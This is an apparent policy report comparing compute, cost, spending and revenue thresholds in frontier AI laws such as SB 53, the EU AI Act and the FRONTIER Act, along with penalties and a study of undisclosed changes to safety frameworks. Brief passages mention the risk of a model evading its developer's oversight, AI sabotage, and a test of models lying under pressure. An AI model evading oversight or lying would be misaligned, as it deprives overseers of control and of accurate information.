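The cost of a training run also depends on when it takes place. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), another iXBT article, reports that H100 rents fell to about 23 percent below their January level before recovering in the spring. If the price had started at $2, that fall would have cut the cost of the example run from $139 million to $107 million, close to SB 1047's $100 million threshold. By October rents were clearly higher than in January, although accounts of the same data differ on how much. iXBT puts the rise at 54 percent, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* at 35 percent. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar threshold each year for consumer inflation, which does not track the price of AI chips. The state could have updated the compute threshold after 2027 but not the dollar threshold,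 according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*.

The cost also depends on how well a developer uses its chips. At 30 percent utilisation the same run takes 93 million chip-hours, and at 50 percent it takes 56 million. If chips rented for $1.50 an hour, the run would cost $139 million at 30 percent utilisation, which is above the $100 million line, and $83 million at 50 percent, which is below it. Under a market-price test, the price a company actually pays for chips doesn't affect whether it crosses the line, but its engineering skill still does.

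### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek-V3 became famous for a reported training cost of under $6 million. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek calculates this figure much as SB 1047 would have, by multiplying its chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2. Its table has three items:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
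| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek states that the total covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes the price of buying the cluster's 2,048 chips. At the illustrative $30,000 each, they would have cost about $61 million, although DeepSeek could use them for many other projects.

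During post-training, DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills into V3 from a model in its R1 series. The table has no entry for training that teacher model, and the 5,000 chip-hours listed for post-training are unlikely to cover it. The $5.6 million therefore omits at least two expenses of building V3 from scratch, the earlier experiments and the teacher's training.

The reported chip-hours look credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), an independent paper, used general formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model like V3, close to the reported 2.8 million. But its cost estimate of $2.9 million was only a little over half the reported cost, because it implied a lower price of about $1.16 per chip-hour.

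V3 would have fallen far below SB 1047's thresholds under any reasonable method. Even at the Nebius price of $4.50 an hour, its reported hours would cost $12.5 million, and its compute is about one-thirtieth of 10^26 operations. Its compute is only a factor of three below the EU's lower threshold, so the choice of what to count could matter there for a model of this kind.

### What to count

Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that SB 53 counts a developer's later modifications of a model along with the original training run. The law's definition does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or abandoned runs. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, and the European Commission give more detail. The Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends a fairly narrow count, while the Commission's general rule is to count all compute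 that contributes to a model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions.

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calculations that only save memory | Exclude | Exclude |
| Discarded versions of a model | Exclude | Exclude if only the staff's lessons carry over |
| Synthetic data | No specific rule | Include generation, unless the data are public |
| Training of a teacher model | No specific rule | Exclude |
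| Training of reward models | No specific rule | Exclude |
| Safety tests | No specific rule | Exclude if purely diagnostic |
| Permitted inaccuracy | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% | 30% of the reported estimate |

**Failed runs and discarded variants.** Training runs crash, and developers sometimes return to an earlier saved version and try again. They also train several variants and keep the best. The Forum would leave out discarded variants because the final model does not explicitly contain what they learned. The Commission likewise excludes experiments that help only by teaching the staff something, but it counts the training of every variant whose weights are averaged into the final model. DeepSeek reported no rollbacks for V3, so failures within its official run would have added little to the cost. A company with a less stable run could spend a substantial amount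 on renting hardware for failed attempts, which a capability-based count would not show.

**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. The Commission counts the computing needed to generate this text, including samples the developer discards. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. If both models are the same size and the samples are equally long, generating 100 samples takes 200 units of computing and training on 10 takes 60. A developer that applied the standard formula only to the training tokens would miss 77 percent of the total.

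The Commission makes an exception for synthetic data that anyone can access, since developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. This is practical, but it also lets a company lower its count by publishing the data it generated, though the public would at least gain access to that data.

**Distillation.** A student model can acquire skills from its teacher with a fraction of the compute used to train the teacher. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's developer does not count the compute used to train the teacher. On a natural reading, the developer does count the compute used to generate private training examples with the teacher, because those examples are synthetic data. Excluding the teacher's training is practical when another company owns the teacher, since the developer may not know how much compute was used. That reason is much weaker when the same company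 trained both models and has the records.

SB 53 partly closes the resulting loophole. A company that trains a very large model, keeps it private and releases a smaller student is still a frontier developer because it trained the large one. But the student may fall below 10^26 operations and so need no transparency report. A company that distils someone else's model could stay outside the law altogether.

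A model's attempts at problems during reinforcement learning resemble synthetic data, so the Commission's rule on private data would seem to cover them, including the unsuccessful ones. The Commission excludes the training of separate "reward models," which score the attempts. A developer could therefore improve the final model by spending heavily on a better reward model, without raising the official total.

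**Safety work.** The Commission excludes evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, from the compute count. Counting them would give a developer near the threshold a reason to test less. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is harder to classify, because it changes the weights and often happens in the same run that makes the model more useful. The Commission counts this training because it includes any compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. An exemption would remove a reason to do less safety training, but it would also tempt companies to label ordinary training as safety work. A narrow exemption for separately recorded safety training might work.

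**Free and open resources.** A developer can download an open-weight model for free and continue training it, though the original training may have used $100 million worth of computing. The Commission generally counts the compute behind existing weights that a developer builds into a new model. This makes sense for estimating what the new model can do, but less for judging whether the developer can afford regulatory costs, because a university laboratory could be assigned a huge compute total without having spent anything.

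### The case for narrow and broad counting

Compute thresholds exist mainly because compute helps predict what a model can do. If that is their purpose, operations that don't affect the finished model should not count. The clearest example is when a developer whose chips have little memory recalculates intermediate results that another developer would store. Counting this work would give two identical models different totals. The argument holds even though the Forum's members have an interest in lower counts, and the Commission also accepts it.

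Narrow counts are also easier to produce consistently. A company's research usually benefits several models, and there is no obvious way to divide the cost among them. If one experiment improves five later models, charging its full cost to each would count that cost five times. Dividing the cost by five would require the company to know in advance how many models would use the result. Because most experiments fail, a count that included them all could penalise a developer for being careful before a large run.

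The argument for counting more than pre-training is that training has changed. When EU officials drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which regulations often fail to account for. A rule that counts mainly pre-training would miss a growing share of what makes a model capable and encourage companies to move work into categories that do not count.

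In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose counting by default all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates in a released model, with specific exceptions allowed under clear criteria. They acknowledge that their evidence is limited. Of the reasoning-model developers they considered, only DeepSeek had published detailed information about its training methods, so they relied partly on informal conversations with company employees.

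Counting compute by default, with a list of exceptions, seems better than listing the activities that count. Under a fixed list of activities, a new training technique would be exempt until officials noticed it and amended the list. Developers would have to explain why something should not count if the rule listed exceptions instead. Those exceptions can include failed experiments and safety tests.

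If a law uses cost to measure a developer's resources, spending on failed runs and abandoned variants is relevant, because only a well-funded company can afford many of them. The cost of training a free open-weight model is not relevant, because it does not reflect the budget of the company that downloaded it. The reverse is true if a law uses compute as a sign of capability, so the open-weight model's training compute counts and the failed runs and abandoned variants do not. SB 1047 tied its cost figure to the same quantity of computing as its 10^26 threshold, so it could not count different items for cost and for compute.

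### Itemised accounts

A developer can avoid much of this dispute by listing pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data, discarded runs, safety training and evaluations on separate lines. Each line would give the type of chip, the chip-hours, the utilisation and the resulting number of operations. The price per hour would go in its own column, with its date and source, so that a change in rental prices did not alter the record of computing. Models and data from other companies would also need an entry, even if the developer could give only a name.

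A regulator could use such an account to calculate both a narrow and a broad total without asking the company to redo its accounts. The regulator could also see more easily when a large amount of work had moved from one category to another between two models. The Commission's guidelines partly provide for this. Under them, the Commission expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, but it does not prescribe a line-by-line format.

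Companies should already have most of the information, because they track the use of such expensive chips for their own planning. Sorting it is harder, since staff would have to label jobs when they run them. Nobody can reliably reconstruct a year later whether a job was a failed experiment or a source of training data. The breakdown would also be commercially sensitive, because a rival could learn a good deal about a company's strategy from how it divides its computing between pre-training and reinforcement learning. That is a reason for companies to keep the detailed account on file or give it to a regulator in confidence, and to publish at most the totals.

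DeepSeek's table, a small public example of the format, lists hours and price separately, so readers can replace the $2 hourly rental price with a current one. The table gives no hours for the earlier experiments or the R1 teacher model, so people outside the company can't add those costs.

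## Using cost, computing power or revenue to decide who must report

Lawmakers have to choose which figure triggers a developer's duty to report. Laws and bills since 2024 use four: the computing power behind one model, the cost of training that model, the developer's total spending on AI, and its revenue. Lawmakers want to cover developers whose models could cause a catastrophe and exempt those that pose little danger or could not afford the paperwork. None of the four figures measures danger directly, so any threshold will cover some harmless developers and miss some dangerous ones.

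### What each test measures

Regulators use **training compute** as a proxy for what a model can do. A developer knows the figure early because it has to reserve chips before training starts, so SB 53 can cover anyone who has begun to train a frontier model. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will.

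A developer can stay under a compute threshold by distilling a larger model. It can also let the finished model work longer on each question, which improves the answers without adding to the compute used in training.

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. First, as methods improve, developers need fewer operations for the same result. If the number of operations needed halved every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2027, and a developer using that amount would be exempt under American law. Second, as chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, so the threshold starts to cover models that are no longer near the frontier.

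**Training cost** also roughly indicates how much money the developer has. A company that can rent $100 million worth of computing for one model can probably also pay a compliance team. The developer can estimate the cost before training, but only by choosing a price for the computing. If prices fall, larger models stay below the threshold, and better methods make those models more capable still. The threshold covers smaller models when prices rise, as they did in 2026.

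A developer that estimates its own training cost has a reason to assume a low price for computing power. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would determine the price instead, but the bill does not specify which date's price to use. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations takes about 35 million chip-hours. That costs $69 million at $2 an hour, roughly the rent for an H100 in January 2026, and $104 million at $3, roughly the rent in August. A rise in rents could therefore bring a model over the bill's cost threshold months after its developer finished it.

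Total AI spending is a proxy for a developer's capacity to build dangerous models, including models it never releases. It includes salaries, failed experiments and the training of teacher models, which a measure based on a single model can miss. It can also give the earliest warning, since companies buy chips and hire researchers long before a large training run. A developer could lower the figure by accepting computing power from an investor instead of paying for it, or by recording research spending as the cost of serving customers. Inflation and rising salaries gradually push more companies over a fixed threshold, while cheaper methods let a capable developer stay below it.

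**Revenue** mainly measures whether a company can afford to comply. Companies already calculate it and auditors check it, so it is the hardest of the four figures to dispute. It is also the last to become available. Under SB 53, a company whose sales pass $500 million in March 2027 does not become a large developer until January 2028, because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer can avoid the test indefinitely by not selling anything. Technical progress does not make a revenue threshold obsolete as it does a compute threshold, but only because revenue is so loosely related to the technology.

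### The thresholds compared

Most statutes combine two tests, and whether they join them with "and" or "or" matters as much as the threshold amounts. The choice determines whether a developer must report only if it meets both tests or if it meets either one.

| Law or bill | Test of the model | Test of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, basic duties | Over 10^26 operations | None |
| SB 53, large developers | Over 10^26 operations | **And** over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
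| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Over 10^26 operations **and** over $100 million in compute cost; **or** distilled from such a model for over $5 million | **And** over $100 million in total on training frontier models |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 operations, **or** designation by the Commission | None |
| Michigan HB 4668 | At least $5 million in computing for one model | **And** at least $100 million in computing over 12 months |
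| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Computing worth over $100 million at US cloud prices | **And** at least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year |
| Massachusetts amendment | Over 10^26 operations | **And either** over $500 million in AI revenue **or** over $1 billion in AI research spending in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | Over 10^26 operations | None |
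| FRONTIER Act, large | Over 10^26 operations | **And** over $50 million in revenue **and** at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over 10^26 operations | **And** over $5 billion in revenue **and** at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |

The original RAISE Act is the only one of these to mention distillation. Its $5 million threshold would not have caught small companies that copy the abilities of a large model, because a developer also had to have spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. The clause mainly kept large companies from exempting their own smaller models. The March 2026 amendments replaced these spending tests with California's combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

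Michigan's 2025 bill HB 4668 has a similar structure. The amounts in the table come from summaries of the bill. Its $5 million threshold is low enough to include many mid-sized models, such as DeepSeek-V3, which reportedly cost $5.6 million. The $100 million threshold then excludes all but the companies that train on a large scale.

The AI Kill Switch Act has the narrowest revenue test, since only money from the covered technology counts. A supermarket chain that runs a model as a sideline would therefore be exempt. It is unclear whether "such technology" means all of a company's systems above the $100 million computing threshold or each one separately. If each is counted separately, the developer of a model released in January would be exempt during the months when the model was newest, because the model would have earned nothing in the previous calendar year. The bill is also vague about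 which computing counts toward the $100 million. Broadband Breakfast describes the figure as the cost of training, but the bill uses the word "developed," which could include experiments as well.

The Massachusetts Legislature's proposed *Amendment #166 to H5562* is unusual because a frontier developer would count as large if it met either the revenue threshold or the research spending threshold. A laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year on research and sells nothing would be a large developer in Massachusetts but not in California.

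### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft from which the federal FRONTIER Act grew, defined a large developer as one with gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The July bill sharply lowered the revenue threshold and added a criterion for AI spending. A company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would face the heavier duties under the bill, but would not have faced them under the draft.

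In the bill's lowest tier, anyone who trains or starts to train a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, regardless of income. For the two higher tiers, a developer must meet both a revenue and a spending threshold, according to the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives and the summary from Rep. Trahan's office. Both amounts are totals for the preceding 36 months and include affiliates. The $50 million revenue threshold therefore averages less than $17 million a year, which a company could earn from one modest product.

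A developer must check on the first day of every month whether it has passed the spending threshold. After the law's initial one-year grace period, a company that passes $1 billion in spending during March would become a large developer on 1 April and have 90 days to publish a framework. This is much faster than under SB 53, which waits until the end of the calendar year.

The FRONTIER Act's spending test ignores how a company books the money. It counts amounts "paid or incurred" for the development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation of AI, whether the company expenses, capitalizes, deducts or amortizes them. Suppose a laboratory buys $1.2 billion of chips for training and expects them to last six years. Its income statement would show a cost of $200 million a year, or $600 million over 36 months. A test based on reported expenses would put the laboratory below $1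 billion, but the bill counts the full $1.2 billion at the time of purchase.

Ball's draft statute instead counts spending that US accounting rules recognize and that is "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research. This has the advantage that an auditor could trace the figure to the company's accounts. But "predominantly" appears to mean that each item counts in full or not at all. The full cost of a data centre would count if 60 percent of its use were for frontier research, but none of it would count at 40 percent. The FRONTIER Act uses only the word "attributable," which suggests splitting each cost in proportion to use, but it gives no method for doing so. Its list of activities leaves out serving customers, so a company that trains and serves models on the same chips would have to divide the cost of those chips between the two uses.

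The federal definition is broader than Ball's in another respect, because it covers spending on any kind of AI. A carmaker's work on self-driving would count towards the $1 billion, as would a social network's work on ranking advertisements. The effect is limited, because the company must also have trained a frontier model. Spending on security and evaluation also counts, so a developer just under the threshold could cross it by testing more. Few companies would be that close, but the sponsors could remove the problem by excluding those two items.

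A more serious weakness is that the definition of an affiliate covers only control "through an intermediary." Read literally, it includes a company that owns a developer through a holding company but not one that owns the developer directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, and the AI Kill Switch Act avoids it by covering any company that controls, is controlled by or shares control with another. Ball goes further and treats a 25 percent voting stake as control. Under his rule, a cloud provider with 26 percent of a laboratory's votes would have to add its own AI spending to the laboratory's.

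The FRONTIER Act also tells the Under Secretary for AI Security to review all the thresholds at least every two years, considering advances in algorithms and hardware, but allows the official only to raise them. This suits the spending and revenue thresholds, which inflation erodes. It doesn't suit a compute threshold when models become more efficient, because they then need fewer operations to reach the same capability. The AI Kill Switch Act has the Secretary of Homeland Security revise its definitions every year without limiting the direction of the changes, and the European Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

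These amounts come from the July text, and Trahan's rewrite could change them.

### Four imagined developers

Four invented cases illustrate the differences. The costs assume chips that rent for $3 an hour and run at 40 percent utilisation, and all four developers make their models available in both the United States and the EU.

- **A rich laboratory without revenue** has raised billions from investors and spends $1.5 billion a year. Its model took 2 × 10^26 operations, worth about $417 million, and it offers the model only as a free preview.
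- **A small company with a distilled model** trained it on the outputs of a rival's frontier model, using 5 × 10^24 operations worth about $10 million. The model is nearly as capable as its teacher. The company has earned $30 million and spent $80 million on AI over three years.
- **A large retailer with one mid-sized model** used 2 × 10^25 operations, worth about $42 million, to build a shopping assistant. It has $40 billion in annual revenue and has spent $2 billion on AI of all kinds in three years.
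- **A private university with a hospital** has $6 billion in annual revenue. It trained a research model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations on donated computing worth about $250 million, and paid only $20 million itself. No university is likely to get such a gift soon, but the case tests the definitions.

| Test | Rich laboratory | Distilled model | Large retailer | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Basic duties only | Missed | Missed | Caught as a large developer |
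| Original RAISE Act | Caught | Missed | Missed | Exempt for academic research |
| EU, 10^25 | Caught | Missed unless designated | Caught | Caught |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Missed | Missed | Missed | Exempt if use is academic |
| FRONTIER Act | Lowest tier | Missed | Missed | Lowest tier |
| AI spending alone, $1 billion over three years | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed |

The FRONTIER Act's spending test seems designed for a rich laboratory with little revenue, but the bill covers such a laboratory only in part. The laboratory would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. However much it spent, it would not need a framework, an audit or registration, because the higher tiers also require revenue. Replacing "and" with "or," as in the Massachusetts amendment, would bring it into the large tier.

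Interest on the laboratory's savings might also push it past the $50 million mark, because the bill does not define "gross revenues." If the laboratory kept $2 billion in government bonds at 4 percent, it would earn $80 million in interest a year and pass the mark within eight months. The laboratory would have a good argument that interest does not count, since accountants usually record it separately from revenue, but a one-line definition in the bill would settle the question.

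The distilled model is the most worrying result, because no test in the table reliably catches it and it may be almost as dangerous as its teacher. Only the EU has a way to deal with it, since the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. But officials have to notice the model first, and they may notice it only after its release. The company would also have to provide the EU's ordinary documentation for general-purpose models. Lowering the American compute threshold to 5 × 10^24 would catch this company, but also many harmless ones.

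The retailer meets both of the FRONTIER Act's dollar tests for a large developer but has no duties under the Act because its model is too small. That seems right for a shopping assistant. A test based only on AI spending would cover the retailer, although under Ball's version much of the $2 billion would not count because it did not go to frontier research. The EU's compute test also covers the retailer, but the AI Act lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

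SB 53 treats the university oddly because its revenue test covers all income. Patients' hospital bills would help make the university a large frontier developer, which must publish a framework. Counting only AI revenue would avoid this. An exemption like the one in the original RAISE Act would too, but it would exempt a model that could be as dangerous as a company's. The FRONTIER Act gives the most sensible result here. It requires basic reports because the model is large, and it omits the heavier duties because the university did not spend $1 billion.

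A university is much more likely to fine-tune someone else's open-weight model than to train its own from scratch. SB 53 generally doesn't cover developers who only fine-tune, because the computing they use themselves must cross the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's shorter wording probably has the same effect but is less explicit.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose instead to place duties on the large companies that develop frontier AI, identifying them by their spending on AI research. Bank supervision is comparable, since officials examine a bank's management, security and reserves as well as its individual loans.

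The best argument for this approach is that many of the dangers come from how a company behaves. Weak security can expose the weights of every model a company has. Staff can give an unreleased model too much access to internal systems, and managers can overrule a safety team. A rule that takes effect when one model crosses a threshold is poorly suited to these problems, especially if the company develops its models continuously and it is hard to tell one from the next.

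A company test is also harder to game, because a company can't lower its total spending by moving work into categories that a compute count leaves out. And a start-up with a budget of $50 million knows that it is far below a $1 billion threshold, so it doesn't have to study how regulators count synthetic data.

Bommasani and colleagues were more skeptical in the California Report. They considered thresholds based on a developer's general size, such as its number of employees, mostly undesirable because a small AI company can have great influence while a large company in another industry may barely use AI. They preferred training compute as an initial filter, combined with other measures. A spending test avoids covering a large company just because it has many employees in shops and warehouses, but it still misses the small, influential AI company.

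A spending test becomes less useful as dangerous capabilities become cheaper to develop. If only companies that spend billions can build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, the test will cover nearly all of them, but if a competent team can distil such a model for $10 million, it will miss the developers least able to afford good safeguards. Distillation and open-weight models are making the second situation more plausible. Supporters of company-based rules can reply that small developers usually trail the largest ones by some months, so reports from the leaders would give the government early warning. Officials could use that time to prepare, though they would not learn from the reports who had copied the model.

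A cost threshold is harder to apply to foreign developers than a compute threshold. An American regulator can estimate the compute used to train a Chinese open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V3 from its published size and training data, but it cannot estimate DeepSeek's total research budget with similar confidence, and the company has not published one. Even honest accounts would be misleading if a developer received government subsidies or donated computing.

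Rules that apply to companies still need to define models, because buyers and researchers want to know how a particular model performed in tests, and a general account of a company's practices cannot replace that. It is sensible to base the framework and audit requirements on the size of the company, and the timing of new reports on the model. The FRONTIER Act roughly follows this plan, and its sponsors describe it that way in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), which refers to "tiered requirements based on the size" of the developer.

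The bill would work better with two changes. Spending alone should be enough to place a laboratory in the large tier, because a laboratory that can spend $1 billion can afford an audit whether or not it has customers. The government also needs a way to designate small but dangerous models. The criteria should be published and companies should have a right of appeal, so that officials cannot use designation against any company they dislike. Designation would often come late, but American law currently has no provision for such models.

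### Penalties as a share of compute cost

SB 1047 also capped its highest penalties at 10 percent of training cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Those caps would have been about $21 million and $63 million for a run of 10^26 operations at $3 per chip-hour, and $100 million and $300 million for a $1 billion run.

Lawmakers had some reason to choose this base. A flat fine that would ruin a small developer may be negligible to a large one, whereas a percentage rises with the investment. A developer can also estimate its potential penalty before training begins, even if it has no revenue. A penalty based on sales would not affect a well-funded laboratory with no sales.

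But the cost of training has little to do with the harm that a violation causes. If two companies ignored the same danger and their models did the same damage, the company with the more efficient engineers would pay less. The limit would also depend on chip prices, falling from $21 million to about $7 million if the same run had taken place when chips rented for $1 an hour.

SB 53 instead sets a flat maximum of $1 million per violation, probably because it punishes different things. SB 1047's highest penalties applied to violations connected with actual harm or an imminent threat, so a court could calculate the cost of the specific model involved. SB 53 punishes failures such as not publishing a framework or not reporting an incident. A missing framework concerns all of a developer's frontier models, so it is unclear which training run should set the fine. SB 53 also has no training-cost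 threshold, so keeping the old penalties would have meant bringing back the cost calculation just to set fines. A lower, fixed amount was presumably also easier to pass after the veto.

The drawback of this simplicity is weak deterrence. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it, and 0.005 percent for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Such a company might rationally accept the fine if publishing a report would delay a valuable release by a week, though bad publicity may worry it more than the fine.

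The newer federal bills raise penalties by charging for each day of a violation, which requires no estimate of compute cost. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation that continues for thirty days could cost a developer $30 million. The AI Kill Switch Act allows up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, and directs officials to consider the company's culpability, its past violations and whether it came forward voluntarily. The EU caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer without revenue can still face a substantial fine. For documentation failures, the EU's approach is better than SB 1047's because turnover is easier to establish than the market value of a training run and does not fall when chips get cheaper.

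## What developers must publish, and what it has revealed

Frontier AI laws require three kinds of public document. California's SB 53 requires a company-wide frontier AI framework and a transparency report for each new model. A separate California law, AB 2013, and the EU's AI Act require a summary of the data used to train a model.

| Document | Who must publish it | Required contents |
|---|---|---|
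| Framework (SB 53) | Large frontier developers | The company's approach to ten topics, such as risk thresholds and the security of model weights |
| Transparency report, basic part (SB 53) | Every frontier developer | Seven facts about the developer and the model |
| Transparency report, risk part (SB 53) | Large frontier developers | Summaries of risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework |
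| Training-data summary (AB 2013) | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use, with no compute threshold | Twelve topics about the data sets |
| Training-data summary (EU) | Providers of general-purpose models | The European Commission's template |

The EU also requires safety documentation, but most of it is not for the public. *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025), a summary of SB 53 by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, contrasts California's public reports with similar EU disclosures, which go directly to regulators.

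### Safety frameworks

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the company uses recognized standards, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and reviews those thresholds and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. It must also describe how the company uses outside evaluators, updates the framework, secures unreleased weights, responds to safety incidents, governs these processes internally, and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

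A company that hires outside evaluators only when it sees fit can comply by writing that down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traces how individual commitments changed. The passages below come from that collection, and an outsider could check some of them far more fully than others.

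| SB 53 topic | Developer and date | What the company commits to | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | xAI, June 2026 | An unquantified "risk acceptance criteria" for each risk, with a margin of security | No, too vague |
| Safeguards and release | Meta, April 2026 | Releasing a high-risk model only after reducing the risk to moderate or lower | Partly |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI, April 2025 | Third-party evaluation at the company's discretion | No, too vague |
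| Updates | Microsoft, February 2026 | Discussing improvements at least every twelve months | Yes, if Microsoft reports the discussions |
| Updates | Anthropic, July 2026 | A changelog with reasons within 30 days of a material update | Yes |

The vagueness in these passages comes from the wording, not from redaction. Meta's rule, for example, is only half precise. Under the previous version, Meta would not release a model externally if its tests showed a "high" risk, and would work on safeguards until the risk was moderate. Since April 2026, Meta has allowed itself to deploy a model that crossed the high threshold before safeguards were applied, if it has "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards would withstand attack. Meta's changelog records the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". An outsider could check whether Meta released a model that it had first rated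 as high-risk, provided Meta publishes the rating, but Meta judges whether the evidence was strong.

A specific commitment can be a weak one. xAI (2025) published a framework dated 30 December, which it said complied with SB 53. The company would deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone could run that test, but a model that lied in 49 percent of cases would have passed. xAI (2026) replaced the document on 30 June, and Zhu found that the new version has only a qualitative criterion in place of the threshold. Nobody outside the company can test whether a system meets that criterion.

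Google DeepMind made a similar change in September 2025. One of its thresholds had referred to AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x," compared with 2020–2024. The new version compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no number. The company said in its announcement it had "sharpened" its definitions.

### Changes that companies did not announce

Zhu's main question was whether a reader could learn about such changes from the company's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change counted as material if it altered the scope of a commitment, its trigger, who was responsible, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. Zhu then calculated two rates:

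Strict silent revision rate = (unmentioned + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

Lenient silent revision rate = unmentioned changes ÷ all material changes

In the eight revisions for which companies gave an account, they did not mention 118 of 392 material changes and only partly announced another 134, naming the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. The lenient rate, which counts only the unmentioned changes, is 30 percent. The strict rate, which also counts the partly announced ones, is 64 percent. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 revision dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and its announcement did not identify the change.

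Of the changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies added 173 new commitments over the same revisions, so weakenings made up just under half of all material changes. By the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Zhu does not conclude that companies hid the weakenings on purpose, since the people who write a changelog may simply be most interested in what is new.

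These figures need some caution. Zhu had no second person to code the texts independently, and used versions of Claude to help classify the changes and check the results. Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent, but the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent. The conclusion that company accounts leave most changes unclear is therefore fairly safe, but how many changes they omit altogether is much less certain.

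SB 53 does not seem to have improved matters so far. The strict rate was 60 percent for three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67 percent for five completed afterwards. One of the five came from Naver, a South Korean company that SB 53 may not cover, but leaving it out makes almost no difference. With so few revisions, the increase could easily be chance. The law requires a large developer that makes a material modification to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but the developer can justify the modification without listing what it changed.

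xAI may not have met even that requirement. Zhu counted 44 material changes in its June 2026 revision, 24 of them weakenings, and found no changelog, post or statement explaining them. If xAI is a large developer under SB 53, this looks like a breach, unless it published a justification that Zhu's search missed. The company could also argue that the revision was not a "material modification," a term the law does not define.

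A better rule would require a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every deletion and insertion. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, though not for the largest. For the revision that Zhu examined in full, the redline showed all five material changes, while the prose accounts published with it left two unclear. A redline takes almost no effort to produce because the company already has both texts. But important changes are hard to spot among trivial ones, so a regulator would also want a short list of the material changes.

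SB 53 also doesn't require developers to keep old versions online. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. By the time of Zhu's study, the framework was in its fourth version and had an itemized changelog, but Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions, so nobody could check the changelog against them. Anthropic had also moved some promises about security audits from its older voluntary policy into the framework without telling readers of the older policy. Zhu classifies this as a relocation and counts it in the total for weakenings. The move may have strengthened the promises, since California can penalize a company for breaking its compliance framework.

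### Transparency reports

The basic part of a transparency report contains only the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. A small frontier developer could comply with a web address, a contact form and five short lines: "3 March 2027," "English and Spanish," "text," "general assistance" and "adults only." A customer would learn nothing from this about whether the model was dangerous.

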